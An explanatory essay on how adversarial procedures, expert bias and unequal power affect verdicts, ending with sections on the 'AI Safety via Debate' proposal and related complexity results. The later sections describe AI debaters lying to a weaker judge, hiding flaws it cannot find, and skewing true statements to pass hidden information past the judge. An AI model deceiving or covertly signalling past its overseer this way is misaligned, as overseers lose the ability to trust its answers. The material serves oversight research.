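Sometimes neither procedure brings out the decisive fact, and the judge has to decide anyway. By Shin's reasoning, an adversarial judge should then have an advantage, because she can hold silence against the party more likely to have proof. Block and Parker tested this with their data in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000) and found that their judges did not reason that way. In the version published as *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004), the inquisitorial judges were more accurate in these cases. The adversarial judges might have done better with an explicit rule about the burden of proof, which they could have followed without working out the reasoning behind it.

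The adversarial judges were also more likely to split the stake equally. Suppose £1,000 belongs entirely to one of two people. An equal split is always wrong by £500. If a judge is 70% sure who should have the money and gives that person all of it, she will be wrong by £1,000 in 30% of such cases, an average error of £300. Splitting the money avoids the risk of a £1,000 error but ignores what she has learned. Dewatripont and Tirole had predicted this tendency towards the middle.

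### Do experts drift towards the side that hired them?

In many disputes, some of the evidence comes from experts paid by one side. Records from real cases show that experts tend to favour the side that hired them, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that these records can't show why. Lawyers look for experts who already lean their way, so the same pattern could appear even if being hired changed nobody's opinion.

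To separate the two explanations, Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). They deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments, one for psychopathic traits and one for the risk of sexual and violent reoffending.

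Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical prosecution expert scored the offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. The effect was clearer on the psychopathy measure, which leaves more to the assessor's judgment. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not recognise their own bias when the researchers later sent them their scores for comparison.

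Later attempts to induce allegiance have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, review two earlier projects on whether a witness's statement is credible. Sauerland and colleagues induced allegiance by sending participants letters from the defence or the prosecution, but Arbiyah and colleagues could not do so with the same materials.

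In an experiment by Otzipka and Volbert, 159 participants with some training in assessing credibility read an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. Each was supposedly working for the defence, a lawyer for the alleged victim, or the court. Those on the alleged victim's side rated the statement's credibility at about 27 out of 100 on average, and those on the defence side at about 20, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The participants' choice of evidence did show bias towards the side they worked for. On a scale from −1 to +1, where a lower score meant putting more weight on evidence against the statement, those working for the defence scored 0.19 lower. Half of the participants used a structured method for comparing rival explanations, but it did not measurably reduce the bias.

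Otzipka and Volbert's study is weaker evidence against the 2013 result than it may seem. Murrie's participants were practising experts who believed they had a real client, whereas more than half of Otzipka and Volbert's were students, and the reward was a €5 or €7 voucher. German experts must also rule out alternative explanations before they call a statement credible, which probably kept everyone's ratings low. Experts do seem to favour the side that hires them, though not always, and more strongly where the task allows more discretion. Hiring a second expert for the other side cancels this bias only if both experts are equally biased.

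### Jurors facing two experts

In *Daubert* (1993), the United States Supreme Court treated opposing experts as a safeguard against bad science. The safeguard depends on jurors being able to tell which expert has the better evidence. It also depends on lawyers recognising flawed research and calling someone to challenge it, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* raises the question of whether they would know enough to do so.

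In her master's research with the psychologist Margaret Kovera, published in 2008, Lora Levett first tested how jurors respond to opposing experts. Members of the public read a trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some read no reply from a prosecution expert, some read a standard reply, and others read a reply that addressed the defence expert's methods.

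Jurors who read a reply from any opposing expert became more sceptical of expert testimony in general. They also gave more guilty verdicts, whether or not the defence expert's research was valid and whether or not the reply dealt with its methods. A useful reply would have hurt the flawed testimony more than the sound testimony. If half of all defence experts have sound research, an opposing expert with this effect misleads the jury as often as they help it.

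Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, looked for the cause in three further studies, using materials that included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors generally sceptical. She also tried to improve the safeguard by correcting for jurors' attitudes and for the way experts present their credentials. These changes showed some promise, but she did not consider the problem solved.

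Milgrom and Roberts's argument for competition assumes that a judge can recognise a decisive fact once someone shows it to her. But Levett's jurors could read that a study had a flaw and still not know how much the flaw mattered. The same capability gap should arise outside court, wherever the people deciding can't assess the method behind a claim.

An opponent may also change what the first expert is willing to say. Boudreau and McCubbins reported in 2008 that competition between two experts in a laboratory experiment led them to tell the truth, and that the people relying on them made better decisions. Levett's transcripts could not show such an effect because the defence expert's testimony was fixed in advance, whoever replied to it.

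## How does unequal power distort an argument, and which rules correct it?

A judge who understands every argument can still reach the wrong verdict if one party has much more power than the other. In the dispute over the garden wall, power could help the builder in four ways. The householder may trust him because he has worked in the village for thirty years. He can pay an engineer to test the soil, which his rival can't afford. His contract may limit any dispute to whether he followed the drawings, so nobody can complain that the drawings were bad. And the labourer who poured the footing may keep quiet about its depth because the builder employs him.

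A rule that addresses one of these problems may not address the others. For example, giving the two contractors equal time to speak would not make the labourer braver.

### Who gets believed

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than he deserves. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, could hardly have caused the injuries described in court, but the white jurors convict him anyway. Fricker excludes innocent mistakes about a speaker's reliability, but includes cases where nobody asks a person to speak because others have already decided that his word is worth little.

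A modest prejudice can reverse a verdict. Suppose the householder is undecided and hears two independent witnesses. One, who is right 90% of the time, says the footing is shallow. The other, who is right 70% of the time, says it isn't. She should then be about 79% sure that it is shallow. If prejudice makes her treat the first witness as right 60% of the time, she will be 39% sure. Hearing a third, equally reliable independent witness agree with the first would raise that only to 49% if she discounted both in the same way.

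In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders made a similar complaint about the idea that citizens should settle political questions by exchanging reasons. Some citizens are better at arguing in the approved manner, and others may argue well and still be ignored. She pointed to research on American juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to talk more and have more influence. Calls for calm, rational discussion could make matters worse by giving a respectable reason for ignoring people who already have trouble getting attention. Sanders suggested that supporters of democracy pay more attention to *testimony*, in which people describe their own experience in their own words and need not look for common ground.

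People who favour deliberation tend to expect assertive, unemotional and orderly speech. Iris Marion Young objected to this expectation in "Communication and the Other" (1996), arguing that it reflects the habits of particular, mostly privileged, groups. Someone who speaks hesitantly or angrily may have equally good reasons for their view. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as proper parts of a discussion.

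Defenders of deliberation have replied in different ways. Seyla Benhabib, in the same volume as Young's essay, accepted that people talk in these ways in everyday life but denied that institutions could adopt them as their public language, since laws need reasons that everyone can examine. John Dryzek, in *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), would admit stories and rhetoric if they don't coerce anyone and they connect the speaker's experience to something more general.

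Dryzek's second condition is useful to a judge who wants facts. If the labourer complains about a rushed Friday afternoon, the householder can ask what that has to do with the wall, and may learn that he stopped digging early. She would miss this if she dismissed him as a rambler. But sincere-sounding stories can be false, so letting people speak in their own way doesn't tell her whom to believe.

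Fricker's remedy is for the hearer to notice her own prejudice and raise her estimate of the speaker's credibility to compensate. But she can't easily tell how far to raise it, and she may go too far. It is safer to make the verdict depend less on anyone's word. A photograph of the footing with a tape measure in it is equally good evidence whoever took it, provided the householder can check that it is genuine.

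### Who decides which reasons count

In 416 BC, Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small island outside the Athenian empire, and demanded that it submit. Thucydides, in his history of the Peloponnesian War, presents the negotiation as a dialogue, though he probably composed much of it himself. The Athenian envoys begin by ruling out arguments about justice, which they say is a question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." They will not claim to deserve their empire, and they do not want to hear that Melos has done them no wrong.

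The Melians can now argue only about interests, so they recast their appeal to justice as an appeal to Athens's interests. They say Athens should preserve the custom of fair treatment because it will need that protection if its empire falls, and that attacking a neutral island will turn other neutrals into enemies. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Melians have had to replace "this is wrong" with "this may harm you", and the Athenians can reply that they are willing to take the risk. The Melians refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children.

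The talks had no neutral judge, as the Melians complain at the start, but a judge doesn't remove the problem if a party can limit what she may consider. In Glazer and Rubinstein's game, five equally important aspects each favor one side, and the side with at least three is right. Suppose the debater with only two could have two of his opponent's aspects declared irrelevant before the debate. He would win with two of the remaining three, even though nobody had lied and the judge had decided correctly on everything she was allowed to hear.

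In his essay on discourse ethics (1983), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set out three rules, adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, that forbid using power to distort an argument. First, anyone able to speak and act may take part. Second, everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs. Third, no pressure, from inside or outside the discussion, may stop a speaker from using these rights. At Melos, the Athenians broke the second rule by excluding justice from the discussion and the third by bringing a fleet.

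Habermas thought that people who argue seriously presuppose these rules, although real discussions only approximate them and need institutions to protect them. His participants also seek an agreement based on good reasons, whereas debaters want to win. Sanders and Young would add that a right to speak does not guarantee that a speaker will be taken seriously. A defender of Habermas can answer that this complaint relies on his standard, since it objects to excluding someone for a reason unrelated to what she said.

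A judge with limited time has to exclude some assertions, as courts do when they refuse hearsay. But she can keep a party with a stake in the verdict from choosing the exclusions. It also helps to set the exclusions before anyone knows whom they will favour.

### When speaking is dangerous

Fear of retaliation removes evidence and also changes what the judge should infer from silence. In the simplified version of Shin's argument, claimants who were right had proof 80% of the time, and the judge kept her error rate to 10% by ruling against any claimant who showed no proof.

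Now suppose that half of the claimants with proof are afraid to show it. The judge then rules against 60% of the claimants who are right, and her error rate rises to 30%. Moving the burden of proof to the defendant doesn't help, because he has proof in only 40% of the cases where he is right, so she would again be wrong 30% of the time. An investigator who can find the evidence without the frightened claimants' help would still be wrong only 20% of the time.

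Retaliation therefore weakens one of the main arguments for adversarial procedure. A judge who treats silence as an admission will punish the people whom the stronger party has frightened. Before she draws that inference, she needs to know whether speaking was safe. She could let witnesses speak confidentially, but their opponents would then find it harder to test what they said.

### How much money cancels a good case

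Economists who study lawsuits often treat them as contests in which each side's chance of winning depends on both the merits and the effort spent. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed a formula of this kind. As Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, write it, the claimant's chance of winning is

*p = Fxᵃ / (Fxᵃ + (1 − F)yᵃ)*

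Here *F*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the claimant's case, *x* is the claimant's spending and *y* is the defendant's. The exponent *a* controls how much spending matters. If both sides spend the same amount, the claimant's chance of winning is *F*.

Suppose *F* is 0.75 and *a* is 1. With equal spending, the claimant wins 75% of the time. If the defendant spends three times as much as the claimant, the claimant's chance drops to 50%, which cancels the advantage in merit. At nine times as much, it drops to 25%. The table shows the ratio of the defendant's spending to the claimant's that makes the contest even.

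| Claimant's chance at equal spending | Spending matters little (*a* = 0.5) | *a* = 1 | Spending matters a lot (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 81 | 9 | 3 |

Hirshleifer and Osborne define justice as a match between the defendant's degree of fault and the claimant's relative success, and find that justice depends on how decisive effort is compared with fault. This standard is rather undemanding for a judge who wants the truth. A claimant who is right but has a case of strength 0.75 still loses a quarter of the time when both sides spend the same. Equal resources prevent money from distorting the evidence, but they don't strengthen weak evidence.

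Unequal spending also needs a cause. De Mot and Faure (2016), in *Third-Party Financing and Litigation Expenditures*, show that if both sides face the same costs and stakes and can afford what they want, they spend the same, however strong the case is. Trouble starts when one of them runs out of money. Suppose £100,000 is at stake, *a* is 1 and the claimant has only £9,000 to spend. Their formulas give these results:

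| Strength of the claim | Claimant spends | Defendant spends | Claimant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, limited budget | £9,000 | £24,000 | 60% |
| 0.8, enough money | £16,000 | £16,000 | 80% |
| 0.2, limited budget | £9,000 | £12,750 | 15% |
| 0.2, enough money | £16,000 | £16,000 | 20% |

The defendant spends more against a strong claimant who is short of money than against one who has enough. The shortage makes the outcome less certain, so each extra pound spent on defence has more effect on the result. If someone funds the strong claim, the defendant cuts his spending by £8,000 and the total bill falls slightly. Funding the weak claim raises the total by more than £10,000 and leaves the claimant about £2,000 worse off on average after costs, so an outside funder has little reason to offer. De Mot and Faure likewise conclude that funders will mainly want strong claims. This reasoning assumes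 that everyone knows how strong the claim is, but a funder may not.

They also review evidence that litigants respond to each other in roughly this way. George Shepherd studied *discovery*, the stage when each side can force the other to hand over evidence, in 369 American federal cases from the early 1960s. When claimants made demands that defendants considered excessive, the defendants retaliated. When defendants made such demands, the claimants tended to retreat.

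One side may also spend more because it has more to lose. In the formula with *a* equal to 1, two parties with enough money spend in proportion to their stakes. If the defendant has three times as much at stake, a plaintiff who would win 75% of the time at equal spending wins only 50% of the time. According to Hovenkamp and Salop, such unequal stakes lead dominant firms in antitrust disputes to systematically outspend the firms that sue them. They argue that the distortion arises because the law forbids certain antitrust settlements, and that most other private lawsuits avoid it.

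In Hirshleifer and Osborne's formula, a party that spends enough can beat any case that isn't perfect. Osório and Luppi dispute this. In their model, part of every argument is unsound, and the opponent can use that part against whoever made it. Suppose 90% of the claimant's argument is solid but only 60% of the defendant's. The claimant wins 65% of the time when both spend the same amount. The defendant has to spend four times as much to bring this down to 50%, and no amount of money brings it below 40%, because every extra argument also gives the claimant something to use. The two models differ on whether a weak argument can backfire. It probably can if the poorer party can spot the weakness and has a chance to reply.

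### Do powerful parties win in practice?

The legal scholar Marc Galanter gave the classic account of this in "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974). He distinguished "one-shotters", such as a tenant facing eviction, from "repeat players", such as a landlord company that goes to court every week. Repeat players know the procedure and the officials, and can accept losing one case if it helps them in later ones. As *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* summarises the argument, they can also settle the cases they are likely to lose and appeal those they are most likely to win.

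This last advantage makes win rates hard to interpret. Researchers often test Galanter's thesis by counting who won. He and Su (2013), for example, coded 2,689 published decisions for *Do the “Haves” Come Out Ahead in Shanghai Courts?* But a company that settles every case it deserves to lose will have an excellent record in court even before a perfectly fair judge.

Repeat players don't always win more, either. In *'To Have and Have Not'*, the economic historian Zorina Khan studied early American civil court records that include the litigants' wealth. Those who sued frequently were richer, but the results of their cases did not depend on wealth. Many of these cases concerned debts. When a signed note settles the matter, extra money may make little difference.

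Randomised trials of free legal help avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to hire a lawyer. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) studied people in Massachusetts who were appealing decisions about unemployment benefits, some of whom were randomly offered representation by Harvard law students. The offer had no statistically significant effect on their chances of winning, and it delayed the decisions. In a 2013 trial by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court all received limited help, and a random group was also offered full representation by a lawyer. About two-thirds of that group kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others.

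The same three researchers found no clear benefit in a similar trial in a specialised housing court, so the subject of the dispute doesn't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that judges and staff in some courts already give people without lawyers more help than others do. A lawyer adds less when an official asks the claimant the right questions than when a passive judge leaves the claimant to work out what matters. In addition, many people in the benefits trial who did not get the offer found help elsewhere, which would have hidden part of any effect.

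These trials measured who won but had no independent record of who should have won. If most of the tenants had good defences they didn't know how to present, the lawyers made the verdicts more accurate. If not, the lawyers may only have shifted the advantage to the other side.

### Equal time

People may not divide the time equally even when everyone is free to speak. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five decide how to redistribute income, varying the number of women and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Women generally spoke less than their share and had less influence. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

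In both cases, the group needed the women's votes. A lone woman can block a decision that must be unanimous, but four men can outvote her under majority rule. The procedure therefore changed who spoke without anyone having to become more confident or less prejudiced. However, the task had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions improved.

Debaters before a judge cannot withhold a vote, so the judge has to protect their speaking time directly. The simplest way is to give each side the same amount. This stops one party from taking up the whole hearing, but not from preparing better for it. A builder who has spent three times as much on soil tests as his opponent can use his twenty minutes to present the best of them. Equal time can also favour a party whose false claim takes less time to make than to refute.

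### Shifting the burden, or letting the judge investigate

If the judge knows that one side is three times richer, she could ask the poorer side for less proof. Osório and Luppi describe a version of the formula for contests in general, with an extra factor that can favour either party. Setting this factor to 3 in the claimant's favour exactly cancels threefold spending by the defendant. Hovenkamp and Salop consider this kind of correction for antitrust, because raising the damages would reduce the distortion but not eliminate it.

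The drawback is that the judge has to know the size of the gap in spending. If she applies the same factor when both sides have spent equally, a claim of strength 0.25 wins half the time. She may not be able to see how much a party spent before the hearing.

A judge could instead rely partly on her own inquiries. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, modelled legal systems by the weight they give to evidence that the judge gathers herself. In this model, two equal parties in a purely adversarial system together spend half the value of the case, so a £100,000 dispute costs them £50,000. If the judge's own findings determine 60% of the award, the parties spend £20,000, because their spending can affect only the remaining 40%.

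The same weight protects a poorer party. Suppose a claimant deserves the full £100,000 but the defendant outspends him three to one. If the award depends only on relative effort, he gets £25,000. If an accurate judicial inquiry carries 60% of the weight and relative effort carries the rest, he gets £70,000. If the inquiry is biased or careless, he may get less, and he can't make up for it by arguing better. Parisi found that the best system usually combines both kinds of evidence.

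An experiment with 234 students in Lausanne tested a related model. In a malpractice dispute, a patient sued a doctor for 100 units, and each chose how much to spend on the case. The researchers represented a more active judge by giving whichever party was in the right a head start of 70 units instead of 20. In the version without settlement talks, the average litigant spent 41 units with the more active judge and 53 with the more passive one, while the theory predicted 15 and 40 respectively. Litigants spent even more after settlement talks had failed.

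Doctors who had taken proper care won more often with the active judge, but this is weak evidence about real judges, because the design guaranteed that the judge's contribution favoured the party in the right. The players also had equal funds, so the experiment did not test what happens when one side has more money. It supports the prediction that people spend less when the judge takes a more active part, and suggests they still spend more than they should.

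### Cross-examination

*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) shows that cross-examination can make verdicts worse, even though it lets a party who can't afford his own evidence test his opponent's.

In the main example, a claimant has to prove his case to a judge who reasons perfectly. Half of the time, there is only one piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. The other half of the time, there is also a second piece that settles the matter. Both sides pay to look for the evidence, and a party who finds it can hide some of it but can't forge any. When the claimant shows only the first piece, the judge doesn't know whether he is hiding the second. The defendant's lawyer can question him to suggest that he is. In some versions, the claimant's own lawyer can then ask him follow-up questions (*redirect examination*).

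| Procedure | Correct verdicts | Honest claimants who fail the questioning | Claimants hiding evidence who fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 76.8% | – | – |
| Cross-examination only | 73.7% | 44% | 85% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 77.4% | 5% | 55% |

Cross-examination catches most of the claimants who are hiding something, but it also makes many honest ones look dishonest. The defendant's lawyer wants as many claimants as possible to fail, so he chooses questions that leave the judge just doubtful enough to rule against them. When a claimant fails, the judge is exactly 50% sure that the claimant is in the right, so she would be correct equally often if she ruled the other way. The questioning therefore replaces some wrong verdicts for claimants with an equal number of wrong verdicts against them.

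Verdicts get worse overall because both sides then look for less evidence. The claimant has less to gain from finding it, and the defendant can rely on questioning instead. The claimant's chance of finding the evidence drops from 86% to 79%, and the defendant's from 50% to 31%.

Redirect examination corrects most of this. The claimant's lawyer can ask the question that the cross-examiner avoided, so only really suspicious answers still count against the claimant. The result is the same as if the judge had asked the questions herself, choosing from the same set. But with a different set of possible questions, Fluet and Lanzi found that cross-examination alone (71.7% correct verdicts) and cross-examination with redirect (76.0%) both did worse than no questioning.

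In their model, both lawyers are also equally good at extracting information. If the claimant's lawyer is much worse, or the claimant has no lawyer, some of the damage from cross-examination is likely to remain. This matters in university hearings on sexual assault, where American policy has changed repeatedly. Opponents of cross-examination argued that it would deter people from reporting assaults, and supporters argued that the accused had a right to it. Under one proposal, the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones. The questioning would then depend less on who has the better lawyer, although the prospect of any questioning could still discourage some people from reporting.

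## Why might a weak judge be able to referee much stronger debaters?

In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debaters are two copies of one model, so they are equally strong. Both may reason far better than the judge, but the researchers hoped that she could referee them.

"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good. But if an equally strong player plays the game out against the champion, the novice can count the score and see who won. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is evidence of which move is best.

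### How the game works

Both copies receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing," and training rewards that copy. As in RLHF, a second model can learn to predict the person's verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, developers can use the opening answers without running the rest of the debate, because the debates were meant to teach the model which answers it could defend.

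In one of the proposal's examples, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that the express service takes only two weeks, and if the first has no answer, Bali wins.

The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing the merits of Alaska and Bali, as two helpful friends might. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii loses, because it has abandoned its original answer. The judge's opinion may change at every turn, so she shouldn't stop as soon as she feels sure. The full case for Bali is a huge tree of possible arguments and replies. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there would be a million debates, and she reads one. She can learn about the others from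 it only if both debaters chose their best replies.

### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Irving and colleagues show how this works for a long calculation, counting the prime numbers in a range. In a small version, the proposer says that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The proposer must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The critic picks the half it thinks is wrong, and the proposer must then split that half in the same way.

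| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | Proposer's split | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 in 49–56, 3 in 57–64 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 in 57–60, 1 in 61–64 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 in 57–58, 1 in 59–60 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 57 is prime, 58 is not | 57 |

The judge now only has to decide whether 57 is prime. It is 3 × 19, so the critic wins. The judge has tested one number out of 64 and checked six small sums to confirm that each pair of counts added up to the count above it.

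The proposer couldn't have avoided this by splitting its total differently, because if a total is false, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must be false too. If the proposer had given the true total, 18, it could have given true counts at every step, and the critic would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number. Doubling the range adds only one turn, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 sums and one test.

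A dispute over a long document can narrow in a similar way. Suppose the proposer defends a proof thousands of pages long, and the critic says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729. By calling it the *first* mistake, the critic accepts everything before it and can't later object to an earlier page. The proposer says which earlier results the lemma follows from, the critic says which step it rejects, and they continue until one inference is left. The judge may be able to check that inference from its logical form without knowing what all the words mean.

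### From one written proof to a full debate

Computer scientists classify questions by how quickly the number of steps needed to answer them grows as the questions get longer. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its cube. For a question 100 symbols long, the cube is a million steps. Trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices would take about 10³⁰ steps, too many for any computer to finish.

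Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. The questions that such a program can answer alone form the class *P*. The class *NP* contains the questions for which it can check a "yes" if somebody supplies the right proof. One example is whether a van can visit 100 towns in under 2,000 miles. Finding a route may be extremely hard, but the judge can check one by adding up the distances. A single AI system that supplies proofs can therefore help the judge with questions that the judge couldn't answer alone.

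Now suppose the system says that its route is the *shortest* possible. Showing her the route doesn't prove that, but a critic could disprove it by showing her a shorter one. The claim has this form:

*∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)*

Here *q* is the question, *x* is the proposer's route, *y* is any rival route and *H* is the judge's program. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so the formula means that there is a route for which, against every rival route, the judge decides for the proposer. The judge doesn't have to examine every rival, because the critic has a reason to find the best one. She compares only two routes, the proposer's and the critic's.

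Each further turn adds another symbol, alternating between "there is" and "for every". A chess player follows the same pattern when she says there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a second move that wins. If the whole formula is true, the proposer has a winning statement whatever the critic says, and if it is false, the critic always has a winning reply.

*PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes counting the primes in an enormous range and working out perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. By a standard theorem, one can rewrite any PSPACE question as an alternating formula with polynomially many turns. So every PSPACE question has a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal debaters produce the right answer. Debates of this kind can't settle questions outside PSPACE, because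 a computer with enough time could work through every possible debate, reusing the same memory for each.

Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The idea of an unlimited prover convincing a polynomial-time judge is older than the debate proposal. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Chandra and others in 1981.

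### What optimal play demands

In this theorem, the judge has little to do because the debaters take on an enormous task. In the prime example, the critic has to know which half contains the false count. A critic that could only guess would have to be right six times in a row, so it would expose the false number in one debate out of 64. With a range of a billion, it would succeed about once in a billion debates. A liar might therefore build an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

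Irving and colleagues therefore called the theorem an analogy and didn't expect practical AI systems to reach all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original framework assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a liar that can use exponentially many. According to Li and colleagues, those protocols solve a more limited class of problems.

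Chance causes another difficulty. If a debater claims that a simulation of 100 coin tosses produced 100 heads, the critic can't point to a false step, because any single toss could have been heads. Halving the dispute works only when each step determines the next. The 2018 proposal left this problem open, but the 2023 protocols also cover systems that behave randomly.

Training also has to find near-optimal play. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both copies of the model become honest, stop being able to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again.

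Even perfect play by both debaters guarantees only that the verdict is correct. In a debate about whether a bridge design is safe, a debater might have several sound arguments and choose the ones that make a particular steel supplier look good. In the mathematical model that Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) present in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a debater can skew its statements slightly without hurting its chances of winning, and so pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

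### Recognising a digit from six pixels

The 2018 paper included one experiment, in which the judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had four or six. They couldn't misreport a pixel. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

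In a second version, the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The table shows how often the judge was right.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Because choosing between two digits seems easier than choosing among ten, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies worked.

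Commitment helped the honest debater a lot, because it could then choose pixels that ruled out one particular rival. The player who moved second also did better. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it went second and 67.4% when it went first. Commitment reduced that gap to three points.

Most of the successful lies involved certain digits, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers blamed the rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels. That rule kept the honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

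The experiment shows that two opposed debaters can choose better evidence than random selection would provide. It doesn't show that the opposition was necessary, since nobody tested a single debater choosing all the pixels. The debaters' moves came from a search program rather than trained models. The program tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge directly, which no debater could do with a person. The judge was at a disadvantage only because it had less information than the debaters, so the experiment didn't test whether a less capable judge could referee them.

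### How much does the judge have to read?

In the prime example, the judge read every count. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge needs to read. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (single 0s or 1s) that a judge must look up, across the question's data and the transcript, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays optimally. She may choose each lookup based on the results of earlier ones.

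The main method is *cross-examination*. Suppose a calculation has about a million elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier bits. The proposer writes down the result of every step, and the critic names one it says is wrong. Identifying one step in a million takes 20 bits, so the judge can decide the case by reading 23 bits: those 20, the disputed result, and the two bits that went into it.

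For harder questions, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The proposer then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have used to reach her verdict, and the critic names a faulty step. The judge needs to check only that step, so the number of lookups grows with the logarithm of the question's length. The main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle with so few lookups are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger version of PSPACE in which the computer also gets a limited amount of advance information for each length of question.

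The judge can't manage with many fewer lookups than this. Each lookup has two possible results, so 10 lookups can lead her to at most 1,023 different places. If the answer depends on every one of a million bits, she needs at least about 20 lookups. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but the theorem guarantees only that some multiple of that number is enough. If the number of steps in the judge's original calculation is the square of the input's length, their formula gives 43 lookups.

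Either number would be very small, but counting lookups doesn't measure human effort. The count leaves out the length of the transcript, which may run to millions of entries. It also depends on the judge being able to check a disputed step with a fixed logical rule. A person who has to decide whether a witness's account supports a conclusion may need an hour and twenty pages of context for that one step. The researchers list related open problems, including whether debates between real language models need so few lookups and what happens when the judge's reasoning is opaque to the debaters.

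### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The practical case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The claim holds for prime counting whenever the critic can count, because any false total must include a false count for some smaller part of the range. It is not guaranteed to hold for ordinary arguments.

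A weak judge might be able to referee stronger debaters mainly because a liar's story has to fit everything the judge can check. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest debater might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit this, so he says it is a blade of grass beside a dog. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie leads to another about a smaller area, until one pixel can settle the dispute. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie.

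Irving and Askell were more cautious about this result in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. A judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. A human liar would struggle to invent details fast enough, but an AI system might not.

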